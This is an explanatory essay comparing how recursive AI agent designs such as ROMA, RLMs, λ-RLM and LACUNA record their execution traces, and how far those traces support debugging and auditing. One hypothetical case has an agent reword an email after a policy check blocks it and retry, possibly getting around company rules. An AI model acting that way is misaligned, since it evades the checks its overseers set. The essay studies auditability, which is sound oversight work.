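# Do explicit execution traces make AI agents easier to inspect and audit than implicit recursion?

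## The claim and the terms it uses

Many AI agents handle a large task by splitting it into smaller tasks, solving those and merging the results. If a smaller task is still too large, the agent splits it again in the same way, which makes the process recursive. Some designers write a fixed program that requests a plan, assigns the smaller tasks, merges the answers and records each step under its own label. Others let the AI model decide as it works whether to call itself, how often and on what. Designers who chose the fixed program have argued that the resulting systems are easier to inspect and audit.

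The clearest published form of that claim is in *ROMA* (2026), by researchers at Sentient and four American universities. ROMA, short for Recursive Open Meta-Agents, is a framework for building agents that split tasks by a fixed procedure. *ROMA* contrasts the framework with Recursive Language Models (RLMs), a method for handling very long inputs that Zhang, Kraska and Khattab introduced in *Recursive Language Models* (2025). It describes RLMs as using "implicit recursion", in which the model calls itself and no separate component controls the process. ROMA moves the recursion outside the model, "exposing task boundaries, dependencies, and aggregation steps as first-class execution traces". A dependency exists when one subtask needs another's result, and aggregation merges subtask results into one result for the parent task. "First-class" is a programming term for something that exists as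 a separate object, which other software can store and search without anyone having to reconstruct it from running text.

According to the ROMA paper, proprietary agents expose no traces and open-source agents typically leave unstructured logs, so when a long run fails near its end, there is rarely a principled way to attribute the failure to an earlier decision. The paper argues that a structured trace should make such failures easier to find.

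*ROMA* does not test whether explicit traces make agents easier to inspect and audit. Its main text reports scores on five benchmarks: SEAL-0 (questions on which web sources conflict), FRAMES (questions that need facts from several Wikipedia pages), SimpleQA (short factual questions), EQ-Bench (long-form fiction) and AbGen (designing experiments for research papers). All five grade the final output, and nobody in these experiments checks a trace for faults. The closest thing to such a test is GEPA+, a prompt-tuning method in which AI models read execution traces along with other feedback and propose better instructions for ROMA's components. GEPA+ raised the fiction score, but the team ran no version with a less structured log, so we can't tell what the structure contributed. The paper leaves finding errors from traces to future work, along with "richer notions of provenance [records of where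 information came from], permissions, and execution guarantees", which the team think safety-critical uses will require.

The word "audit" comes from a second version of the claim. In *The Y-Combinator for LLMs*, Roy, Ji and colleagues (2026) object that the RLM loop is "difficult to bound and audit" and describe their own controller as auditable. Their system, λ-RLM, lets the model answer only small questions at the bottom of the recursion. A planner fixes everything else before the run starts, including the maximum depth and the number of model calls, and carries it out with a short list of verified operations. This is more explicit than ROMA, where a language model still writes the plan and only the procedure around it is fixed. Knowing in advance that a program will stop after a certain number of calls helps an auditor, but it is different from being able to establish afterwards what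 the program did. Roy and colleagues compared λ-RLM with RLMs on accuracy and speed.

### Agents, scaffolds and recursion

A language model is a program that has learned from a very large amount of text to produce text in reply to text. An agent is a language model that runs in a loop, where it plans, calls tools such as a search engine or a database, and acts over several steps. The model needs an ordinary program around it, the scaffold, to decide when to call it, what input to give it and what to do with its output. *Inside the Scaffold* (Rombaut, 2026) examines the source code of 13 coding agents and counts as scaffolding the control loop, the tool definitions, the handling of stored state and the choice of what text the model sees. *Recursive Models for Long-Horizon Reasoning* (2026) defines a scaffold more formally as a fixed controller that keeps the text of a run, sends queries to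 models and tools, and behaves deterministically between queries. Many engineers call all or part of this a "harness", and usage was still unsettled when Hugging Face published *Harness, Scaffold, and the AI Agent Terms Worth Getting Right* (2026).

Recursion is easiest to see in a household chore. To count the photographs in a box that may contain other boxes:

1. If the box holds only loose photographs, count them.
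2. If it holds other boxes, count the photographs in each of those by these same rules.
3. Add up the counts, including any loose photographs, and report the total.

Step 2 is the recursive step, because the procedure refers to itself. Step 3 is aggregation. An agent does the same with tasks instead of boxes. *Recursive Agent Optimization* (2026) defines recursive agents as those that can delegate subtasks to new instances of themselves, which can delegate in turn. Recursion depth is the number of these delegations nested inside one another. An agent that searches the web forty times in a single loop has not recursed, because tool calls and repeated steps within one task do not add depth.

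In explicit recursion, a fixed scheme splits the task and declares the task boundaries, dependencies and merging steps. In implicit recursion, the model decides all this as it runs, and no separate component declares the structure. An implicit system still has a scaffold. Zhang and colleagues call an RLM a scaffold because it gives the model a programming environment and a function for calling itself, and the model writes code that uses them. Explicit and implicit systems differ in how much the scaffold fixes. Rombaut's survey suggests that the two labels shouldn't be treated as strictly separate categories, since 11 of the 13 coding agents combined several kinds of control loop, and their designs lay along a spectrum from fixed pipelines to open-ended search. Recursive agents probably vary in the same way, with λ-RLM near one end, RLMs near the other, and ROMA somewhere between.

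Another kind, latent recursion, happens inside the network. The model repeats a computation on its own activations, the numbers that pass between its layers, without producing text at each repetition.

### Traces and trees

An execution trace is the stored record of a run. On its engineering pages, the AI company Anthropic uses "transcript", "trace" and "trajectory" interchangeably for the complete record of a trial, including its outputs, tool calls, reasoning and intermediate results. It distinguishes this record from the outcome. For example, a flight-booking agent may end its transcript by saying that it has booked the flight, but the outcome is whether a reservation exists in the airline's database.

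An execution tree is a trace in which each task is a node, stored with its input, its output, its place in the tree and links to the subtasks it started. The tree holds information that a chronological log lacks. Foldvik (2026), in *Causal-Temporal Event Graphs*, shows this with two different trees that yield the same log. For example, the log r, a, b, c fits a tree in which r started the other three tasks, but also one in which r started a, a started b, and b started c. If b went wrong, an engineer looking for the cause would check r's instructions to b in the first case and task a in the second. The timestamps don't show which tree is correct, so Foldvik concludes that the system should record the links as it runs rather than leave people to infer them later.

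In Foldvik's model, every node except the root has exactly one parent, the event that gave rise to it, so the tree doesn't show when one subtask uses another's result. For example, an agent may have to find out who a team's top scorer is before it can look up that player's age, but the tree shows those two subtasks only as siblings with the same parent. ROMA therefore stores a second set of links, from each subtask to the siblings whose results it waits for. These links are the "dependencies" in the ROMA team's claim, and ordinary traces often lack them. Nian, Yuan and colleagues (2026) remark in *Auditable Agents* that a trace usually records what each step did but not what it relied on.

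### Inspecting and auditing

Inspecting and auditing are different jobs, though the two words often appear together, and what helps with one does not necessarily help with the other. Inspecting a run means understanding it or finding the fault in it. The inspector is often an engineer who built the system, has full access to it and needs only a good enough explanation to fix the problem. Auditing a run means establishing for a third party what the system did, which component did it and on whose authority.

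Auditing also requires that someone who was not present at the run be able to reconstruct it from evidence they can check for themselves (*When Only the Final Text Survives*, 2026). *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) asks that an agent's decisions and actions remain "reconstructible and verifiable by authorised parties" during and after the run. Nian and colleagues divide auditing into five questions: what happened, in what context, whether it complied with the rules, who was responsible, and whether the evidence is trustworthy. They use "auditability" only for a property of the system: whether it produces and preserves enough trustworthy evidence to answer these questions.

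One of their cases shows how a trace can be enough for inspection but not for an audit. A company's agent looks up customer records and then sends an email, and the recipient complains that it contained private information. If the trace holds the full text of the lookup and the email, an engineer can compare the two and find the leak in minutes. But the trace does not record that a policy check blocked the agent's first email, or that the agent changed the wording and tried again, and a human approved the new version. An auditor therefore cannot tell whether the email was ordinary or a retry that got around the company's rules, and cannot name the person who approved it.

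An execution tree would have helped only if the scaffold had stored each attempt, block and approval. A tree with a single node for "send the email", marked complete, would omit the same information as the flat trace. Conversely, a signed list of every action and its approver could satisfy an auditor, but the engineer still couldn't tell from it why the agent included the private details.

### Four questions inside the claim

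Anyone who says that explicit recursion makes agents easier to inspect and audit is answering four questions at once:

1. Is the record complete?
2. Is it true to what happened?
3. Can a reader use it?
4. Does the alternative really lack it?

Whether a record is complete depends on what it is used for. Nian and colleagues describe a log that shows an agent queried a database but omits the query and the data returned, so nobody can reconstruct the action. They also prove a proposition that they admit is not deep. If a rule depends on a fact, such as prior approval, that none of the relevant steps recorded, nobody can decide from the log whether the agent complied, however many events it holds. The structure of a record therefore cannot make up for a missing field. An execution tree supplies some fields that flat logs tend to omit, above all each task's parent, but may lack others. *The 2026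 Singapore Consensus*, for instance, calls for developers to log the plans an agent rejected, and a tree of the tasks it carried out has no natural place for them. The evidence on completeness comes from theory, from what systems store and from what audit standards require.

The truth of a trace is harder to judge, because a trace mixes two sorts of text. The scaffold records some events as they occur, such as which tool ran, when, and with what inputs. These entries are reliable unless the software has a bug or someone alters the file later, and cryptographic signatures can expose alteration. The model writes the rest, including its plans, its reasons and its summaries of what it found, which are closer to testimony. *AI Agent Observability in Finance* (2026), a survey of trading agents, recommends treating the agent's own narrative as "a claim to test" against the records. Much of ROMA's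 tree is text written by a model, including the plan at each branching and the summary that goes up to the parent, and the team concede that a summary may omit critical evidence. A signature on such a summary would prove that nobody had changed it, but not that it was accurate when the model wrote it. The relevant evidence comes from experiments on faithfulness, the degree to which a stated plan or reason matches what produced the behaviour.

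A complete and accurate record may still be of little use to its reader. Researchers test this by giving people or AI models the traces of failed runs and asking which component and which step caused the failure, a task known as failure attribution. For the claim about recursion, the most informative experiments would keep the run the same and vary only the form of the record. If readers do no better with a tree than with a flat log of the same events, then the tree's extra information does not help them, at least for that task.

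RLMs can also leave a detailed record of a run, though the ROMA team's wording suggests otherwise. Zhang and colleagues studied their own system's trajectories closely enough to sort runs by the first way the model tried to split the task, and to count the runs with syntax errors in the model's code. Their software library, *Recursive Language Models (RLMs)*, has an optional logger that captures the full trajectory, including every sub-call, and a viewer for browsing it. The logger is off by default, so an RLM run may well leave no full record, but that is a choice about settings and has little to do with recursion. The terms "explicit" and "implicit" describe who decides on the structure, and either kind of system can run with or without logging.

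That narrows the claim to a comparison between two records. One declares its tasks and dependencies in a fixed format. The other consists of code that a model wrote and the calls that code made, so a reader has to infer what the model was trying to do from, say, a loop over four hundred slices of a document. It is plausible that the declared version is easier to read, but also that a competent programmer or another AI model would find the code perfectly clear, and perhaps more trustworthy than a plan in prose, since the code is what actually ran. Settling this would require comparing both kinds of system on the same tasks, with logging on in both. Latent recursion is the exception, because its repeated steps produce no text to log, and any account of them has to come from studying the network's activations.

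## How the systems recurse and what record each leaves

To find a fault in a recursive run, a reader needs to know where each task began and ended, which earlier results it depended on, and how the system merged the results. Five published designs record these facts in different forms, depending on what controls the recursion. In ROMA and λ-RLM, an ordinary program controls it. In LACUNA and RLMs, the model writes code that makes further model calls, though LACUNA checks the code before it runs. In the fifth, the model opens and closes subproblems within its own output.

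### A fixed procedure around the model

ROMA applies one short procedure to every task, large or small. The pseudocode in *ROMA* comes down to this:

```
solve(task):
    if is_atomic(task):            # Atomizer
        return execute(task)       # Executor
    subtasks = plan(task)          # Planner
    results = []
    for each subtask in subtasks:
        add solve(subtask) to results
    return aggregate(results)      # Aggregator
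```

The Atomizer decides whether the task is small enough to do directly. If it is, an Executor does it. There are separate Executors for searching, reasoning, writing and running code. If it isn't, the Planner writes a set of subtasks, which should not overlap and together should cover the whole task. The procedure then starts again on each subtask. When all of them have finished, the Aggregator merges their results and passes the merged result to the parent.

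The loop above treats the subtasks as a plain list, but the Planner returns a graph that includes the links between siblings. If a third subtask needs the results of the first two, the program runs those two in parallel and holds the third until both are done. The links don't record whether a task used the earlier results or what it took from them.

Because every component has a fixed input and output format, ordinary software can check parts of the record. Sentient's *Releases*, the release notes for the ROMA software, lists an integrity check on the task graph, a viewer for execution trees and checkpoints for long runs. An integrity check can catch a plan in which two subtasks depend on each other, but not a subtask the Planner left out, since a graph with a missing node is still valid. *ROMA* acknowledges that planning may miss parts of a task or duplicate them.

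λ-RLM takes the planning away from the model as well. It has a library of seven ordinary operations, which Roy and colleagues verified in advance. The main ones are split (cut a text into pieces), map (do the same thing to every piece), filter (keep the pieces that pass a test) and reduce (combine a list into one result). The only other thing in the library is a call to the model. With these parts, the whole recursion is:

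```
solve(P):
    if length(P) <= τ:
        return model(P)
    pieces = split(P, k)
    return reduce(⊕, map(solve, pieces))
```

P is the input, τ is the longest piece the program will give the model, k is the number of pieces in each split, and ⊕ is the merging rule. The program chooses the rule by showing the model the input's length and first 500 characters and asking it to pick one of six task types, such as "classify" or "summarise". A lookup table supplies the rest of the plan.

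Roy and colleagues prove that the recursion always stops and give a formula for the number of model calls. For an input of length n, the depth is d = ⌈log_k(n/τ)⌉ (rounded up to a whole number) and the system makes k^d + 1 calls, where the extra call picks from the menu. For example, if the input is three million tokens (the words and word fragments that models process), τ is 100,000 and k is 2, the depth is 5 and the system makes 33 calls.

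The formula only approximates the number of model calls. Some plans drop irrelevant pieces before the model reads them, which lowers the number. Two of the six plans, those for summarising and for questions that combine several facts, end with another call that the formula leaves out, in which a model writes the merged result. In the other four, ordinary code does the merging.

Even so, a reader has very little to work out about a λ-RLM run. The program existed before the run, so anyone with the input and the settings can recompute every split and, for four of the plans, every merge. The menu choice and the model's answers on the small pieces remain uncertain. A wrong menu choice would misdirect the entire run, but a reader would know where to look for it.

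### Recursion in code that the model writes

*LACUNA* (Zhao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) lets the model write the recursion itself and uses a compiler to check it. A programmer leaves a gap in a program by writing `agent[T](task)`, where `task` is an instruction in ordinary language and `T` is the type of value that belongs in the gap, such as a whole number or a list of names. When the run reaches the gap, the model writes Scala code to fill it. That code may contain further gaps, each with its own instruction and type. For example, a request for a report on several topics can turn into one research call per topic, followed by a call that writes up the findings.

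The compiler accepts or rejects each piece of code as a whole. In one of the paper's examples, the model must subtract 50 from a balance of 100 and return the new balance as a number. Its code subtracts the 50 but then returns text instead of a number. A system that detected the error only when it ran that line would already have changed the balance. LACUNA runs none of the code, so the balance stays at 100, and the model gets the compiler's error message and tries again. On BrowseComp-Plus, a test of difficult research questions, the compiler rejected 8.6% of the code that one model wrote. It rejected 22.4% of the same model's code on simulated customer service for a shop, and 89% of a weaker model's code on a telecoms version.

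The record shows each call's instruction, result type and place in the program. With an optional Scala feature switched on, the compiler also limits the code to the tools that the surrounding program makes available at that place. An auditor could therefore establish from the program text what a call was able to do, as long as the developers had also forbidden two known ways around the check. But the compiler can check only that a result is a list of percentages, not that the percentages are correct.

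RLMs run the model's code without a check of this kind. The system puts the user's prompt into a variable in a programming session and gives the model a description of the variable instead of the text. In simplified form, the algorithm that Zhang and colleagues give is:

```
state = new session with the prompt in a variable
add to state a function that calls a model
history = [short description of state]
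repeat:
    code = model(history)
    state, output = run(code, state)
    add code and a short description of output to history
    if the variable Final has a value:
        return Final
```

Only the beginning of each output and its length go back into the history, so the model has to keep long results in variables and process them with further model calls, which it can put inside a loop. By default, each call goes to a plain language model, but with a higher depth limit it can start another RLM with its own session. DSPy, a library for programming with language models, includes a version called *RLM* that returns the results of these calls as Python values, which the code can store and combine. ROMA's components are also built with DSPy, so the library doesn't determine which of the two kinds of recursion a system uses.

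The documentation for RLM, the software Zhang and colleagues released, describes an optional log. Each line covers one pass through the loop and contains the prompt, the model's reply, the code, its output, any errors, times and token counts. It also lists every model call the code made, with the prompt and response, so a reader can tell which piece of code started which call. The format has no field for a call's purpose, the earlier results it relied on or the way the code merged the answers, so a reader has to look for these in the code.

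### Recursion in the model's own text

Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain*, use the same name for a different design. Their model's vocabulary includes four special markers, for the start and end of a call and the start and end of a return. When the model writes a subproblem between the call markers, the system starts a fresh context containing only that subproblem. The same model works on it and may open further calls. When it writes an answer between the return markers, the system goes back to the parent's context and adds the answer, without the working.

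One of their examples is add(square(double(2)), 1), in arithmetic that keeps only the last digit:

1. The model opens a call for square(double(2)).
2. Inside it, the model opens a call for double(2), which returns 4.
3. The model squares 4, keeps the last digit of 16 and returns 6.
4. Back at the top, it adds 1 and gives 7.

The system also keeps the complete sequence, including the working that the parent never received. Since the markers nest like brackets, a short program can replay the sequence and rebuild the tree of calls exactly, so this flat record avoids the ambiguity that Foldvik found in flat logs. The system has to do the same replay before every new token to work out which text to give the model. The model writes its calls and returns as text that people can read, whereas recursion inside the network leaves no such text.

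Fresh contexts also limit what a reader must check to explain an answer. When a model does all its reasoning in one growing text, any earlier passage may influence what it writes next. Yang and colleagues show that such a model can learn to copy an intermediate value that is still in the text, because in training that value happened to equal the final answer. A model in a fresh context can't do this. Apart from its training, everything that led to its answer is in the subproblem it started with and the answers to its own calls. RLM sub-calls get the same benefit, and so to a large extent do ROMA's Executors, which work on local context. The benefit comes from isolating each subtask and doesn't require a declared plan.

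### One task through ROMA and an RLM

Suppose a user supplies 200 annual reports, 50 from each of four industries. The user wants to know which industry raised its prices most on average and what reasons its companies gave.

In one possible ROMA run, the Atomizer decides that the task is too large, and the Planner writes six subtasks. The first four each find the average price rise in one industry. The fifth compares the averages once the first four are done. The sixth must wait for the fifth, then collects the reasons from companies in the winning industry. Fifty reports are too many for one Executor, so the Planner splits each of the four averaging tasks, and later the sixth task, into five batches of ten reports. The finished tree has 32 nodes and takes at least 70 model calls: 32 for the Atomizer, 6 for the Planner, 26 for the Executors and 6 for the Aggregator.

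An RLM might write this instead, once it has sorted the reports by company and industry:

```
rises = {}
for r in reports:
    reply = llm_query("By what percentage did this company raise "
                      "its prices? Reply with a number only. " + r.text)
    rises.setdefault(r.industry, []).append(float(reply))

averages = {i: sum(v) / len(v) for i, v in rises.items()}
top = max(averages, key=averages.get)

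reasons = [llm_query("Why did this company raise its prices? " + r.text)
           for r in reports if r.industry == top]
Final = top + ": " + llm_query("Summarise: " + " ".join(reasons))
```

This makes 251 model calls: 200 to find the price rises, 50 to find the reasons and one to write the summary. λ-RLM could find the price rises with its aggregation plan, but none of its six plans goes through the documents a second time with a question that depends on the first answer. The user would have to run λ-RLM twice, or a programmer would have to add an operation.

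Suppose one energy company gave no figure, the system counted this as a rise of zero, and energy lost first place as a result. In the ROMA tree, a reader can trace the wrong comparison to the energy average and then to its five batches. If a batch result notes the missing figure, the reader can check how the Aggregator handled it. This may mean redoing the average by hand, since the Aggregator might have written only "energy: 4.1%". In the RLM log, the reader can list the 200 replies, look for odd ones and open the call that returned zero. The code also shows that the error arose because the prompt required a number and gave the model no way to report a missing figure.

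Across the five designs, the structural facts sit in the following places:

| System | Task boundaries | Dependencies | Aggregation |
|---|---|---|---|
| ROMA | One node per task, with a written description | Links to the sibling tasks it waits for | Text that a model writes at each parent node |
| λ-RLM | Pieces of the input, cut by a known rule | Fixed by the plan before the run | Known operations in four plans, a final model call in two |
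| LACUNA | Each nested call, with its instruction and type | Variables in code that a compiler has checked | Checked code or another model call |
| RLM | Each model call, listed under the code that made it | Variables in unchecked code | Code or another model call |
| Call and return markers | Markers in the text | Only the wording of each call | The parent's text after each return |

### Declared structure and structure read from code

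ROMA's record has explicit fields for its structure, while a reader of an RLM log has to infer it from code. Zhang and colleagues' analysis illustrates the work involved. They ran GPT-5 on OOLONG, a test in which the model has to classify almost every line of a long list, and varied the worked examples in its instructions. They then categorized how each run first tried to split the task. Worked examples improved both the first split and the final score, even when they were unrelated to the task. An RLM log has no field for the first split, so someone has to interpret the code before counting anything. In ROMA, the first split is always the Planner's output at the root, so a user could fetch it for a thousand runs with a simple query.

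Other facts are easier to get from code. The Python interpreter reports syntax errors automatically, so Zhang and colleagues could count the runs that contained one. Qwen3-Coder, an open model, made far more of these errors than GPT-5, even in runs that ended with the right answer. Zhang and colleagues use this to explain why Qwen3-Coder did worse on average when they allowed deeper recursion. But its mean score over four tests fell only slightly, from about 43% at depth one to 41.5% at depth three, and on one test its score rose by 24 points. The traces show that the errors were common, but they are weaker evidence that the errors caused the drop in the average.

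One failed run is better evidence that code is readable, because Zhang and colleagues could tell from the log what had happened. Qwen3-Coder had to list all pairs of users who met a certain condition. It classified the entries with model calls, built the list of pairs in code and stored it in a variable, but failed to return it in the required form. It then checked the list and repeated the whole process several times. Finally, it ignored the variable and wrote out an answer directly, which was wrong.

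Wang (2026), working outside the original team, reproduced part of the RLM experiments with two other models in *Think, But Don't Overthink* and also diagnosed failures from the raw responses. In one test, the model had to find a "magic number" hidden in a long text, but it answered with the magic numbers of nuclear physics, which it can only have known from training. In another case, every RLM run with Kimi K2 failed because the model wrapped its reasoning in tags that the scaffold's software for reading answers didn't expect. Wang also concludes that deep recursion makes models "overthink", but that is harder to establish from logs, and the evidence is a single run of 20 questions in each condition.

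An RLM can also write out its structure if prompted. For a test of long chains of linked problems, Zhang and colleagues added instructions that told the model to begin by getting a plan in a fixed format. The plan lists each subproblem with an identifier, its exact wording and the identifiers of the subproblems it depends on. The model then solves them in order and stores each answer under its identifier. GPT-5.2 solved 50.6% of the problems as a plain RLM and 65.6% with these instructions. A log of such a run would contain nearly everything that a ROMA tree does, but the model can drop the plan halfway. ROMA's program cannot proceed without building a tree, so every run leaves one. This guarantee is the advantage of explicit recursion, and it matters most to people who have to process many runs in the same way.

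A merge done in code is easier to check than one written by a model. In the worked example, the RLM computes the averages by dividing a sum by a count, and anyone can repeat that on the logged replies and get the same result. ROMA's Aggregator is a model that reads the children's results and writes a new text. In ROMA's runs on long-form fiction, it read about 33,000 tokens on average and wrote about 1,200. To check that kind of merge, a reader has to reread the material and judge whether the shorter text is fair and whether it left out evidence. The contrast isn't complete, since ROMA's Planner can pass a calculation to an Executor that runs code, and an RLM needs a model to summarise the companies' reasons because code can merge numbers and labels but can't summarise an argument.

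Coverage and dependencies are also easier to verify in code. A loop over `reports` goes through all 200 unless it stops with an error, whereas someone has to read the Planner's descriptions to check that ROMA's batches cover all 200. ROMA's link between the fifth and sixth subtasks shows only that one waited for the other, but the RLM's code shows that the variable `top` determined which reports the second loop would read. The inferred structure is more precise here than the declared one, at least for a reader who is comfortable with code. For a manager or external auditor who isn't, a tree with a sentence at each node is probably the better record.

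### Why RLMs avoid written-out subtasks

Zhang and colleagues deliberately left declared subtasks out of their design. They compare an RLM with a similar scaffold that can run code and call a second model, but only as separate actions. The model in that scaffold has to write out each subtask, so it can delegate only a few "explicitly verbalized tasks" before it reaches its output limit. They say the system in an earlier description of ROMA has the same weakness. On their project page, *Recursive Language Models (RLMs)*, they make the same point about software in general, saying they want to move away from the standard format in which models request tools and sub-agents.

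For 200 reports this hardly matters. But comparing every report with every other would involve 19,900 pairs, and no model is going to write a task description for each. Code could handle them all with one more loop. ROMA can partly avoid the problem because each Planner writes only a few subtasks and the next level down writes the rest, so no single output has to hold the complete list. The total planning still grows with the number of subtasks, and for 19,900 it would be very large.

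The experiments support making model calls in loops, but they don't show whether writing out the subtasks would have been worse. On OOLONG-Pairs, which asks for all pairs of entries that meet some condition, GPT-5 scored 43.9% as an RLM that could run code but not call other models. It scored 58.0% with one level of calls and 76.0% with three levels. The most similar alternative tested, an agent that could also make model calls from code, scored 28.4%. But that agent had the whole input in its context, so it differed from the RLM in more than the form of its subtasks.

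Easy delegation can make the record very long. On OOLONG, Qwen3-Coder averaged about 500 calls in the runs it got right. In one run on a list of 3,182 questions, it wrote a function that made a separate model call for every line, and a single step of that run shows 382 calls. GPT-5 made around ten for the same kind of task. Zhang and colleagues added a warning to Qwen3-Coder's instructions because without it the model would make thousands of calls for basic tasks. They describe some example runs in words because the full versions are too long to print.

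In the price-rise example, the log would hold the prompt of every call, so it would contain all 200 reports, 50 of them twice. At 15,000 tokens per report, that is 3.75 million tokens, more than anyone will read from start to finish. ROMA's Executors have to read the same reports, so a ROMA log with every prompt in full would be about as long. The tree provides a short index to that material, with 32 entries in this case.

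A long log may still be easy to search if it is regular. The first 200 calls in the example come from one line of code and differ only in the report they contain. A reader can put the replies in a table and sort them, which would be much harder with 200 subtasks that a Planner had worded individually. The calls lose this regularity when they are themselves RLMs, because each writes its own program. Wang found redundant calls and repeated checking at depth two. On the magic-number test, DeepSeek v3.2 took 3.6 seconds per question on its own, 89.3 seconds as an RLM with one level of calls, and 344.5 seconds with two.

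Of the five systems, λ-RLM has the record whose length is easiest to predict. LACUNA's developers can set a maximum depth for nested calls, but the default leaves the depth to the model. In an RLM, the size of the context limits how many times the main model can write code, but each piece of code can start any number of calls. Zhang and colleagues list runaway calls among their unsolved problems.

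## Theory: what an execution tree lets a reader do

The strongest theoretical argument for recording an agent's structure comes from algorithmic debugging, which the computer scientist Ehud Shapiro proposed in 1982 for logic programming. The method locates a fault in a program by asking someone whether the program's intermediate results are correct. *A Survey of Algorithmic Debugging* (Caballero, Riesco and Silva, 2017) describes how other researchers extended it to most kinds of programming language.

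The method works on an execution tree, in which a node's children are the smaller computations it relied on. If a node's result is wrong and all its children's results are right, the fault is in that node. If a child's result is also wrong, the node's error may have come from the child.

If the final answer is wrong, the tree must contain at least one such node. A reader can find one by starting at the root. If all the root's children are right, the root is at fault. Otherwise, the reader moves to a wrong child and repeats the check. The tree is finite, so the search must end, at the latest at a node with no children.

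Silva (2011), in *A Survey on Algorithmic Debugging Strategies*, gives the example of a program that should sort the list 2, 1, 3 but returns 2, 3, 1. It works by sorting all but the first number and then inserting the first number in its place. The search comes down to four questions:

1. Should sorting 1, 3 give 3, 1? No.
2. Should sorting 3 on its own give 3? Yes.
3. Should inserting 1 into the list 3 give 3, 1? No.
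4. Should inserting 1 into an empty list give 1? Yes.

The insertion in question 3 is wrong, but the only computation it relied on is right, so the fault is in the insertion rule, where the programmer wrote a comparison backwards. The person answering the questions never has to look at the code.

The same reasoning applies to an agent's tasks. In ROMA, a wrong result at the bottom of the tree points to the Executor, or to the Atomizer for not splitting the task further, while a wrong result above correct children points to the Planner or the Aggregator. A reader with only a chronological log would first have to work out which results fed into which. But the method requires only each task's parent, inputs and result, and an RLM log also has these if it lists each model call under the code that made it.

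### Searching the tree

Judging a node narrows the reader's search to its subtree if the node is wrong, and rules out that subtree if the node is right. Top-down search checks the root's children one at a time until it reaches a wrong one, then does the same with that node's children. If each node has b children and there are d levels below the root, this takes at most b × d judgements.

Shapiro's own method, divide-and-query, picks the node with the largest subtree that holds no more than half of the remaining nodes. Silva says it needs roughly b × log₂ n judgements in the worst case for a tree of n nodes. Its advantage over top-down search is greatest in long, narrow trees. In a chain of 100 tasks where each starts only the next, top-down search may need 99 judgements, but divide-and-query needs at most seven.

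Insa and Silva (2011), in *Optimal Divide and Query (extended version)*, tested the methods on 28 programs. They treated each node in turn as the faulty one and counted the questions needed to find it, assuming every answer was correct. The number of questions averaged about 14.6% of the number of nodes for divide-and-query, about 21% for top-down search and 51% for bottom-up search. In the largest tree, with 4,619 nodes, the averages were about 13 questions for divide-and-query, 21 for top-down search and 2,310 for bottom-up search.

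Asking fewer questions doesn't always reduce the reader's work. Divide-and-query jumps between unrelated parts of a run, which makes its questions harder to answer, according to both Silva and the user guide for Mercury, a logic programming language.

Agents' trees may often be shallow and bushy. A tree with four children per node and three levels below the root has 1 + 4 + 16 + 64 = 85 nodes. A reader who knows that the final answer is wrong judges at most four nodes per level, so top-down search needs at most 12 judgements. If the fault is equally likely to be in any node, the average is just under eight. Silva recommends a form of top-down search whenever the depth is less than log₂ of the number of nodes, which is about 6.4 here. Divide-and-query would still need up to 11 judgements, because no single judgement can split this tree in half.

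These counts assume that the reader never makes a mistake. If each judgement is right 90% of the time and errors are independent, all 12 are right only 0.9¹² ≈ 28% of the time. To have a 90% chance of getting all 12 right, the reader would need about 99.1% accuracy on each. The 90% accuracy per judgement is only an illustration, and models' accuracy on real traces has to be measured by experiment.

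The reader also gets no warning after a mistaken judgement. If the reader accepts a wrong child and correctly accepts its siblings, the search stops and reports their parent as faulty. If the reader rejects a sound child, the search usually reports that child as faulty. Caballero and colleagues describe a debugger called Freja that lets users answer "maybe" and returns to those answers if the search fails.

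### What counts as a wrong result

Many of an agent's tasks lack the clear definition that sorting a list has. *AgentStepper* (2026), which adapts ordinary debugging tools to coding agents, points out that much of an agent's behaviour is not explicitly programmed and emerges as the program, the model and the environment interact. In ROMA, a subtask's specification is whatever the Planner wrote. "Find the average price rise among the energy companies" doesn't specify whether to give large companies more weight or how to treat a company that gave no figure. An answer of "4.1%" is neither right nor wrong until the reader decides these points, and two careful readers could decide differently.

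A subtask may also follow its instructions and still produce a useless result because its input was wrong. In the example of the 200 annual reports, the system counted a missing figure as zero, and energy lost first place. The last subtask then collected reasons from companies in the wrong industry. If the reader marks its result as wrong, the search checks its five batches, finds no errors there and wrongly identifies the subtask as the source of the error. Some debuggers therefore accept another answer, "inadmissible", which means that the computation should never have received this input. The search then leaves the subtree and looks for the source of the input. ROMA's links between siblings would take the reader from the last subtask to the comparison, and from there to the energy average. Declared dependencies are an advantage here over a tree that shows only parents and children.

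Sometimes no single node is responsible for a failure. *DoVer* (2025) points out that a run may contain several separate failures, and that responsibility can be ambiguous when agents misunderstand one another. It intervenes in the run to test whether the suspected fault was the cause. Ordinary programs have a milder form of this problem. Silva shows that if a tree contains two faulty nodes, the search may stop at one unrelated to the error the user noticed.

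### Information outside the recorded links

Algorithmic debugging works best when a result depends only on the inputs in its node. Agents often break this condition by sharing files, databases and web pages. Suppose one subtask wrongly overwrites a table of exchange rates, and another subtask in a different branch later reads it. The second subtask's result is wrong but none of its children's results are, so the search locates the fault there instead of in the first subtask.

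Debuggers for languages such as Java reduce the problem by storing the values of relevant variables before and after each call, but this is often impossible for a database or a website. Caballero and colleagues report that algorithmic debuggers generally didn't handle programs that used outside sources, and say they knew of only one that could debug concurrent programs. Agents routinely use outside sources, and ROMA runs independent subtasks in parallel.

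Foldvik tries to specify exactly what the links in a recursive agent's record can guarantee, using causal-temporal event graphs. Each graph is a tree of events. Every event has a type and a time, and must be later than its parent. An agent can extend the graph either by adding new events under an existing one, or by calling a subagent, waiting for its finished graph and attaching that graph under the event that made the call. Foldvik proves that any record built this way from a single starting event is a valid graph. Each agent can keep its own part of the record without a central coordinator, and if the run crashes, the events recorded so far still form a valid graph.

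The proof concerns only the form of the record. Foldvik distinguishes "well-formed" links from "correct" ones. An engineer could attach every event to the wrong parent and still get a well-formed graph, provided the times were in order. The links alone also don't show how deep the recursion went, because a parent receives only a subagent's finished graph, and a single agent could have produced the same graph by adding the events itself. An auditor who needed to know the depth would have to rely on the event types or other data in the record.

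The rule that each event has one parent excludes events with several causes, such as ROMA's Aggregator merging five batch results into one text. Foldvik adopts the rule partly because a parent agent can't tell which event inside a subagent's run influenced its next step without inspecting that run. The model also leaves out messages between agents that aren't parent and child. Foldvik names both as subjects for later work.

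The single-parent rule does less harm to debugging than it might seem to, because the reader mainly needs to see everything a node received. In the price example, if the comparison node stores the four averages as its input, the reader can judge whether it compared them correctly, even though the tree doesn't show where they came from. The reader can't judge this if the node stores only the instruction "compare the averages".

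### Judging a node on its own

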